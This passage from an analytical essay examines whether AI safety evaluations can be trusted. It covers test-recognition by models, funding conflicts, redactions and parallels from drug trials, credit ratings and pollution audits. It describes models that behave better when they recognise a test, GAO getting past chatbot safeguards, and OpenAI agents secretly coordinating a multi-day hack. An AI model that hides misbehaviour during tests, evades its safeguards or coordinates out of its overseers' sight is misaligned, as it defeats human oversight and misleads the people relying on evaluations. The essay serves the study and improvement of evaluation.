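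Business customers often face the opposite mismatch, in which the tested product is safer than the one they deploy. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, points out that safety results in the Opus 5 system card were consistently better with the instructions Anthropic gives the model in its own chat app than on the bare developer interface. Anthropic recommends that companies building on that interface, such as the bank, add comparable safeguards. If the bank builds its assistant without them, the better scores describe a product its customers will never use. AI security vendors benefit from making this point, but the bank can check it by running the same 200 attacks with its own instructions loaded.

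The same model can get different scores on tests that sound alike. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from a test in which no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that on a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

A test also differs from real use if the model can tell them apart. In 2025, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, showed models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people would have done so about 92% of the time. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models increasingly recognise tests.

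Recognising a test affects a model's safety score only if the model then behaves differently, but the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The developer can truthfully announce that misbehaviour in testing has fallen by three quarters, although customers will see no change. Even the developer might not notice this form of safetywashing, because the test results would look the same if the model had started to behave better.

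The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that classifies a request as a test may comply on the basis that no harm will follow. An evaluator who doesn't know how the model responds to suspected tests cannot simply add a correction to the score.

Developers now also use models to help run the tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug its evaluation tools and analyse results. There was no sign that the model had altered anything in its own favour, and fixing the tools faster may have made the results more accurate. But this practice would be hard to defend if the model recognised that it was being tested and had a stake in the outcome. Using a different model, or the previous one, would avoid most of the problem.

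### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, so developers could not have supplied a special version or picked the questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each of the four produced, in under 12 hours, information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

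In every case, GAO's prompts triggered the product's safeguards. The chatbots refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got around this with common techniques. A benchmark that sends one message and marks the first reply would have recorded those refusals as successes. Some benchmarks, such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, include well-known tricks, but an investigator who has several hours and can respond to each refusal tests a product harder than a fixed list of prompts does.

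The tests show that someone could defeat the safeguards, but not how often people would. GAO did not name the chatbot behind each result or try the same task on all four, so a seller cannot fairly use the report to claim that its product is safer than a rival's. GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Developers have replaced most of the models since the spring, but a buyer who assumes that the new ones would pass is relying on the same kind of scores that the old ones had.

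### Registered plans, fuller reports and hidden questions

Researchers have proposed several ways to make flattering scores harder to produce. One is preregistration, a form of which the AI Security Institute adopted in 2024. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, builds it into a six-phase protocol. The evaluator sets goals, designs the test and writes a project plan, then files all of this in a public or private repository that records the date. After that, it collects the data, analyses them and draws conclusions. The evaluator may change the plan, but the final report must list and explain every departure from it.

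Registering test plans works best against selective reporting. If the vendor with 27 versions had to register each test, a buyer who could see the register would find 27 plans and one published result, and could discount that result or ask for the others. But registration works only if the vendor registers every test. A vendor that can test in private can run the test, see that the product passes, and then register a plan to run it again. A buyer could prevent this by requiring the outside evaluator to file the plan and to keep the test items from the vendor until the evaluation is over.

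*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators report the circumstances of a test along with its result. An audit card would state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. It would also list the evaluation's assumptions and limitations and give reasons for the choices made.

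To see how far current practice fell short, they scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three reports, all from developers, mentioned selection or payment. Reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on that point. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a highly independent evaluator would still get zero if its report didn't mention its independence. Standards such as AEF-1 have since called for more.

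Anthropic's post on Auto Mode would do quite well by these criteria. It gives the number of scenarios and runs, the versions of both tools, the model that the attacks were built for, and the fact that Anthropic commissioned the test. It leaves out how Anthropic chose Trajectory Labs and on what terms. A reader with a complete card could have worked out the 4% limit and seen that nobody had tailored the attacks to Opus 5, but could not have learned from the card that a tailored attack would succeed most of the time.

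Hidden test items are useful but have a similar limit. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, which rules out the simplest explanation of the perfect score, that Anthropic had trained its models on the answers. Apollo's second round also made good use of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement went beyond the attacks that Apollo had shared. But secrecy also stops other researchers from checking whether the scenarios were hard or varied enough. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing old items once they have replaced them, or by letting a second evaluator inspect the current ones in confidence. Redactions by a developer create a related difficulty, because readers cannot assess the evidence that was removed.

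The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, also favours keeping test items private, and government backing could turn such practices into requirements that a purchasing officer can put in a tender. But the guidance does not cover agents or red teaming, so it would not have applied to the Auto Mode test or the attack that followed. It also gives no advice on interpreting results, so it could not have stopped people from describing the problem as solved after a clean record in 72 scenarios.

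Only people who try to invent new attacks can provide much evidence about them. A buyer could ask an evaluator to give skilled attackers a fixed period with the finished product, let them adapt to its defences, and report how much time and money they needed to break it. FAR.AI's estimates in dollars and the AI Security Institute's in hours are of this kind. Readers are unlikely to take a figure such as "seven hours" to mean that the product cannot be broken. But a vendor that chose a weak team could report an impressive number of hours, so the buyer would also need to know who the attackers were and what else they had broken.

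## Whether funding and personal ties change findings

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators report better results for developers that pay them or might one day hire them. Studies of similar effects in medicine, finance and pollution control give a rough idea of what to expect in AI.

### Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

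Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies choose which trials to sponsor, so part of the gap may exist because they fund trials of drugs they already expect to work.

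Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies. An earlier review of 30 studies, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggested that the gap arose because companies compared their product with an unsuitable alternative and left some results unpublished.

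An AI developer could do both, and an expert who checked the published tests line by line would find nothing wrong.

The figure of 1.27 probably applies better to developers' own tests than to outside ones, because "sponsored" studies include those the company ran itself. Newer data suggest that mixed funding may reduce how often results favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those funded by industry and other sources.

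The evidence from medicine is less encouraging about disclosure, on which AEF-1 mostly relies. When an earlier version of the Cochrane review appeared, Joel Lexchin told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that a decade of changes, including trial registries and more openness about data, "haven't made any difference". However, researchers could discover the bias only because most trial reports state who paid. Only three of the 20 AI evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored mentioned selection or payment, so nobody could check those reports for bias in the same way.

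### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

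While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those that probably earned it a higher fee.

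Ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up one category. The increase saved the borrower about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable explanation of the same increase: a company that pays an agency may also share more information with it. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies' predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies, so some of their optimism may have been justified.

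An AI evaluator that works with a developer often sees unreleased models and internal records that an outsider never will. If its report is more favorable than an outsider's, the evaluator may have been lenient with a client, or it may have seen good safeguards that the outsider missed.

Commissioned AI evaluations resemble credit ratings more than drug trials, because an outsider judges a client that may hire it again and publishes a verdict for others to rely on. But S&P rated large numbers of bonds on one scale, whereas AI evaluators write a few long reports with no common scale, so a bias of a fifth of a rating category could easily go unnoticed.

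Charging investors instead doesn't guarantee neutral ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that such ratings probably lean towards what the paying investors want, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors of its own. An agency's owners may also influence its ratings. Two shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more generous ratings than S&P to companies in which those shareholders had important investments.

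### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants over two years. They left 240 under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

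- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned more (52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

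The engineers also checked a sample of plants in the old system and found that 29% of the ordinary audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often with a reading just under it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law on particulates, but only 7% were cited under standard audits.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants then polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project.

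The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. A plant could have bribed a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who still relied on plants for work would have wanted a reputation for leniency even with rechecks.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors filed false passes 29% of the time despite several safeguards. Gujarat certified its auditors, recertified them every two years, and could strike them off for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. This is also relevant to AI because California's registry of AI auditors uses some of the same safeguards and, like Gujarat's old system, lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor.

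The 29% figure does not predict a rate for AI evaluations. Some of Gujarat's auditors probably never took the measurements at all, and nobody has suggested that METR or Apollo Research invents data. AI evaluators also have reputations among experts who read their work closely. But the engineers in Gujarat could check an audit by measuring the same chimney a few days later. No similar measurement can check a judgement that a model poses a "low" risk of escaping human control, so bias in the developer's favour would be harder to detect.

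### Who funds the main AI evaluators

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations and cannot accept any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its founder, Barnes, described an earlier, looser policy that allowed such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

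An organisation with that much money would stay solvent even if it offended a developer. But METR also uses the companies' models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering, through what it calls "significant free tokens". It could presumably buy much of this use at the public price, but it could not buy access to unreleased models.

Transluce accepts donations from AI developers' employees and publishes how much it receives. Transluce says these donations made up 38% of its 2025 revenue (32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees) and came without conditions. Its policy also treats organizations that a developer's board substantially governs, such as the OpenAI Foundation, as part of the developer, which prevents a company from routing money through its charity unnoticed.

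How the money is split between sources matters more than the total. If Transluce criticises OpenAI, readers may wonder whether it was influenced by the larger sum from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A group of individual donors is harder to please or offend than one company, and Anthropic's staff may include some of the company's harshest critics. Still, losing a third of its revenue would hurt any nonprofit, and those donors would be the most likely to notice a damning report on Anthropic.

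Apollo Research charges for its work under a conflict policy that calls for a fair market fee that never depends on the result. It refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from venture investors and set aside a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

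Apollo Research also sells Watcher, a product that lets security teams monitor and control AI agents (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). A few months after that update, Anthropic published Apollo's test of the classifier in Claude Code's Auto Mode, which does a similar job. Apollo might have wanted the classifier to look poor, since that could help sell Watcher, or it might have wanted to please Anthropic and win more work. There is no sign that either motive affected the 7% miss rate. Still, a disclosure that covered only whether Apollo was paid would have left out its interest in selling Watcher.

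Others are in a similar position. *The case for AGI safety products* names Irregular, Gray Swan and Goodfire among the companies building safety tools. As mentioned earlier, Goodfire also assesses OpenAI and has Anthropic as an investor. The study of Moody's found that the agency favoured companies its owners had invested in. Here the investor competes with the company being assessed, so the worry is that Goodfire might be too harsh, unless it hopes to sell OpenAI its tools.

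### Promptfoo, FrontierMath and Common Sense Media

OpenAI has formed closer ties with three organisations that test or rate AI products, each in a different way.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software companies use to attack their own AI applications and compare models from different developers. OpenAI said the open-source version would continue, so anyone can still check the code for favouritism. But a Promptfoo comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic would now come from a tool that one of them owns, and an evaluation of OpenAI by Promptfoo's staff would fail AEF-1's rule on control. The purchase may also affect testing startups that OpenAI hasn't bought, because founders who hope to sell their company to an AI developer have a reason not to embarrass the most likely buyers.

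FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, measures capability, not safety, but it is the clearest case of funding that readers should have known about earlier. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, a record. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have pushed harder to be open. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

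Epoch then tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, a result unfavorable to OpenAI. The difference from the announced figure doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the released model differed from the one in the announcement and the set of problems had changed. Epoch now relies mainly on donors, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million donation in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with roots in effective altruism.

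Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, rates films, apps and AI products for families. In January 2024 it formed a partnership with OpenAI to produce guidance on AI for parents, teachers and teenagers, and in January 2026 the two jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of AI. Between those dates, Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT and three rival chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The partnership clearly didn't stop it from criticizing OpenAI's product, but ratings written by a partner can't show whether the partnership softened them. A parent comparing ChatGPT with Gemini should at least know about the partnership.

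### Shared donors and a small field

Most conflict-of-interest rules address links between one evaluator and one developer. Bak-Coleman thinks the larger problem is the network around them. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators that call themselves independent, and staff move among all three.

Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked at a research centre and a philanthropy that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism. The philanthropy, Longview, runs pooled funds that are among METR's donors. Bak-Coleman also points to a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

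He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". He takes his test from METR's own conflict policy, under which a conflict depends on whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

The comparison with oil is effective but a little unfair. An oil company's charity would presumably want to hear that oil is safe, whereas many effective altruist donors give because they fear AI, even if some of them also own shares in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic and might gain from a report that makes the company look safe, but he has also spent heavily on people who warn about AI. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable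 vehicles. That would reduce the personal gain, but the network would be just as close.

His argument works better as a warning about shared blind spots and public trust than as evidence that anyone has distorted a result. If most evaluators come from the same few institutions, they may all worry about AI escaping human control and neglect, say, biased decisions about benefits, even if every one of them is honest.

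According to Curi, some AI executives share the White House officials' view that evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Such closeness would make evaluators too lenient, while the ties to effective altruism that critics attack might make them too alarmed. Both biases could exist, and they would not necessarily cancel out.

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

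AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge frontier models. This is largely true. METR lists only 25 technical staff, and someone who has helped train a large model will know where its developer might have cut corners. This explains why the ties exist, but they may still affect findings, and people in a small field have more reason to stay on good terms with possible future employers.

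### Evidence from AI evaluators' own reports

METR has published findings that developers would not have chosen. In May 2026, it reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

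METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This result is uncomfortable for Anthropic but doesn't threaten a product.

METR's findings in August were worse for OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. METR's staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

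These reports show that METR doesn't simply say what developers want, but they can't rule out a smaller bias. Even in Gujarat, some ordinary audits led to citations, yet the system as a whole hid most violations. To detect a bias, a researcher would need to know what the same evaluator would have written without the relationship.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to answering that, because METR describes how the relationship affected its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment. METR says that its need for good working relations with them shaped the process and some smaller judgements:

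- Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information.
- METR set a fairly high bar for which redactions it contested.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author drops claims that are both weak and irrelevant. The last item matters most to buyers, since a company choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI wants that comparison. The option to withdraw silently could also have hidden unfavorable results, as with the unpublished drug trials, though all four named companies stayed. METR's account is unusually frank, but it is a self-assessment and doesn't measure how much the report would otherwise have differed.

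A statistical study would be difficult for now. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 in partnership with a developer and three with no company involvement. Those three are all about Chinese models, so any difference in tone between the two groups could be due to the relationship with the developer, the models or the country.

There are also far too few reports to detect an effect of the size found in medicine. If sponsorship had the same effect in AI and raised the share of favourable findings from 50% to about 64%, a study would need roughly 200 sponsored and 200 unsponsored reports to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A better approach would be to have paid and unpaid evaluators test the same model with the same access, as Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds. If reports stated who chose and paid the evaluator, researchers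 could start collecting such pairs of evaluations.

### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers keep paying for evaluations, but through a common fund that selects and pays the assessors, so developers no longer choose them. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year for the leading companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period.

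The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud. If a pooled fund had paid for the audits, Enron would still have paid Andersen the consulting fees. A fund for AI evaluations would therefore also need a rule about evaluators' other business, such as the software that Apollo sells.

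Pooled funding would help evaluators that depend on fees, because an assessor who wrote a harsh report on one developer could still expect work from the fund. It would help METR much less, since METR takes no fees but depends on developers for access. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked the fund's choices could withdraw its money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the initial funding, which would make the nonprofit's independence especially important.

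Apollo's policy allows for something like this, because Apollo asks clients for market fees only until the field reaches a state where "other mechanisms may be promising".

### Assignment by someone else

A further step would be to let no one choose the auditor, as in Gujarat. Since 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, so that neither auditors nor regulators can influence the assignments, according to J-PAL. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price.

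In the earlier example of two registered auditors, every company with weak controls went to the lenient one. Random assignment would send about half of them to the careful auditor. Developers would also gain nothing from an auditor's reputation for leniency.

AI has too few qualified evaluators to copy this fully. Perhaps only two or three teams can test how much a model helps with biological weapons, and a developer can reasonably object to showing its secrets to a firm in which a rival has invested. A workable version might let the developer reject one name from a short list and publish the reason. But even a randomly chosen evaluator needs access, and unless a law or contract obliges the developer to cooperate, it can comply slowly with an evaluator it dislikes.

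The rechecks would be easier to borrow. If a second team repeats a random 20% of results, an evaluator who skews ten results has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them rechecked. The second team would need to test the same version of the system with the same settings, and it should answer to someone other than the developer. This works for attack success rates but much less well for overall judgements about risk.

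### Cooling-off periods and several evaluators

A cooling-off period deals with job moves, which pooled funding and assignment don't address. The studies of drug trials, credit ratings and pollution audits don't show how much bias it would prevent, and keeping even a few people off a project would be a significant loss for a team of 25. Donors and spouses would need separate rules.

Using several evaluators on one question helps most when their interests differ. Suppose each of four evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or about 0.16%. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a blind spot they all share, perhaps because they trained in the same places and read the same papers, that chance is about 10%, roughly 60 times higher. A developer could therefore hire four members of Bak-Coleman's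 network and get much less protection than four independent evaluators would provide.

A buyer would do better with evaluators who answer to different people, such as a nonprofit funded by donations, a government institute and a security firm paid by the buyer. Cisco and the US Commerce Department both had reasons to find fault with DeepSeek's R1. Their agreement would have been more convincing if a third tester with something to gain from DeepSeek's success had reached the same result.

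## Whether outside evaluators can see and publish enough

Even evaluators with different interests will all miss a flaw if the developer doesn't show it to any of them. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model that staff already use internally could tamper with its successor's training long before either is released. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo believes that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

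Only the developer can supply unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff. In return, it usually gets a say in what the evaluator publishes, and it can refuse to work with the evaluator again. Buyers may therefore learn less from an evaluator with more access. Suppose Finch, the invented vendor from earlier, has raised its safety score without making its assistant any safer. A tester who has only the public product has a 20% chance of discovering this and can publish freely. A tester inside Finch has a 60% chance of discovering it, but Finch would allow publication only a quarter of the time, so buyers have a 15% chance of hearing about it. In the earlier example, if score work won the ranking half the time, safety work became the better choice for Finch only when the chance of exposure reached about 17%. The outside tester's 20% is enough to deter Finch, but the inside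 tester's 15% is not. If Finch allowed publication half the time, the inside tester's chance of exposing it would rise to 30%, and the extra access would be worth having.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

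*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The records included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold. Someone who knew only the launch dates would have missed any unreleased model that was already helping to build the next one.

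METR published its assessment on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

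The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, could give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A rate of 1.1 times the earlier one would hardly count as an acceleration, so METR's judgement that the rate had doubled also depends on its other evidence.

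The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as Lorica (2026) also noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal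 model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had broad redaction rights. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

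Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. This is a good reason to hide a training method, especially for readers who worry that AI is advancing too fast.

But nobody outside can check whether each redaction served that purpose. Suppose an evaluator has ten strong pieces of evidence, eight for a doubling and two against. If the developer removes six, readers might see two on each side, or four in favour and none against. They cannot infer from the remaining evidence what the evaluator saw, even if the developer chose its redactions honestly.

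Anthropic allowed an awkward headline to appear just before its share sale, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. This counts slightly in its favour. But investors may well have welcomed the news that the company's products were improving twice as fast, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a finding that threatened sales.

Other developers may also judge secrecy differently. Later in November, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026) called the release "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI evidently thought it could publish some internal evidence about the pace of progress without revealing too much.

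#### Expert judgement in place of evidence

The case for letting an expert see secret material and publish a conclusion rests on a comparison with financial auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, questions whether AI is ready for this approach. She points out that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned to game the benchmark in training.

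Accountants mostly agree on how to count a company's cash, so investors lose little by not seeing the bank statements. But two competent AI evaluators could read the same confidential file and reach different conclusions about risk. METR's team, for example, was not unanimous about the acceleration. If readers can see the evidence, they can join the debate, and the field can gradually develop the standards an auditor would need.

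Cotra's argument is much stronger for broad judgements about risk than for simple measurements. If an evaluator reports that 12 of 200 attacks succeeded, a bank doesn't need to read the 12 attacks to understand the result, and publishing them would help criminals.

#### Redactions in METR's other reports

Anthropic's November redactions were unusual for METR's work. In its report on four companies in spring 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had held back anything important to METR's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could compare what the public would read with the full text.

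Anthropic had a different kind of control over METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. Anthropic supplied the main evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten business days to test the model with its reasoning visible. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

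A right to edit can do more harm than a right to redact, because readers can notice a gap and ask about it but can't see that a sentence has been softened. METR could have refused to approve the text, though that might have left the system card with no outside view at all. In November, METR lost most of its best evidence but kept sole control of its conclusions, which was probably the better arrangement.

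### The public and private risk reports

METR's access showed it how close Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two, which no one without that access could have found. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reported. The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

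"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning sign. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In the document it filed for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment and had read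 only the redacted version, thought from that reading that Anthropic had already met it.

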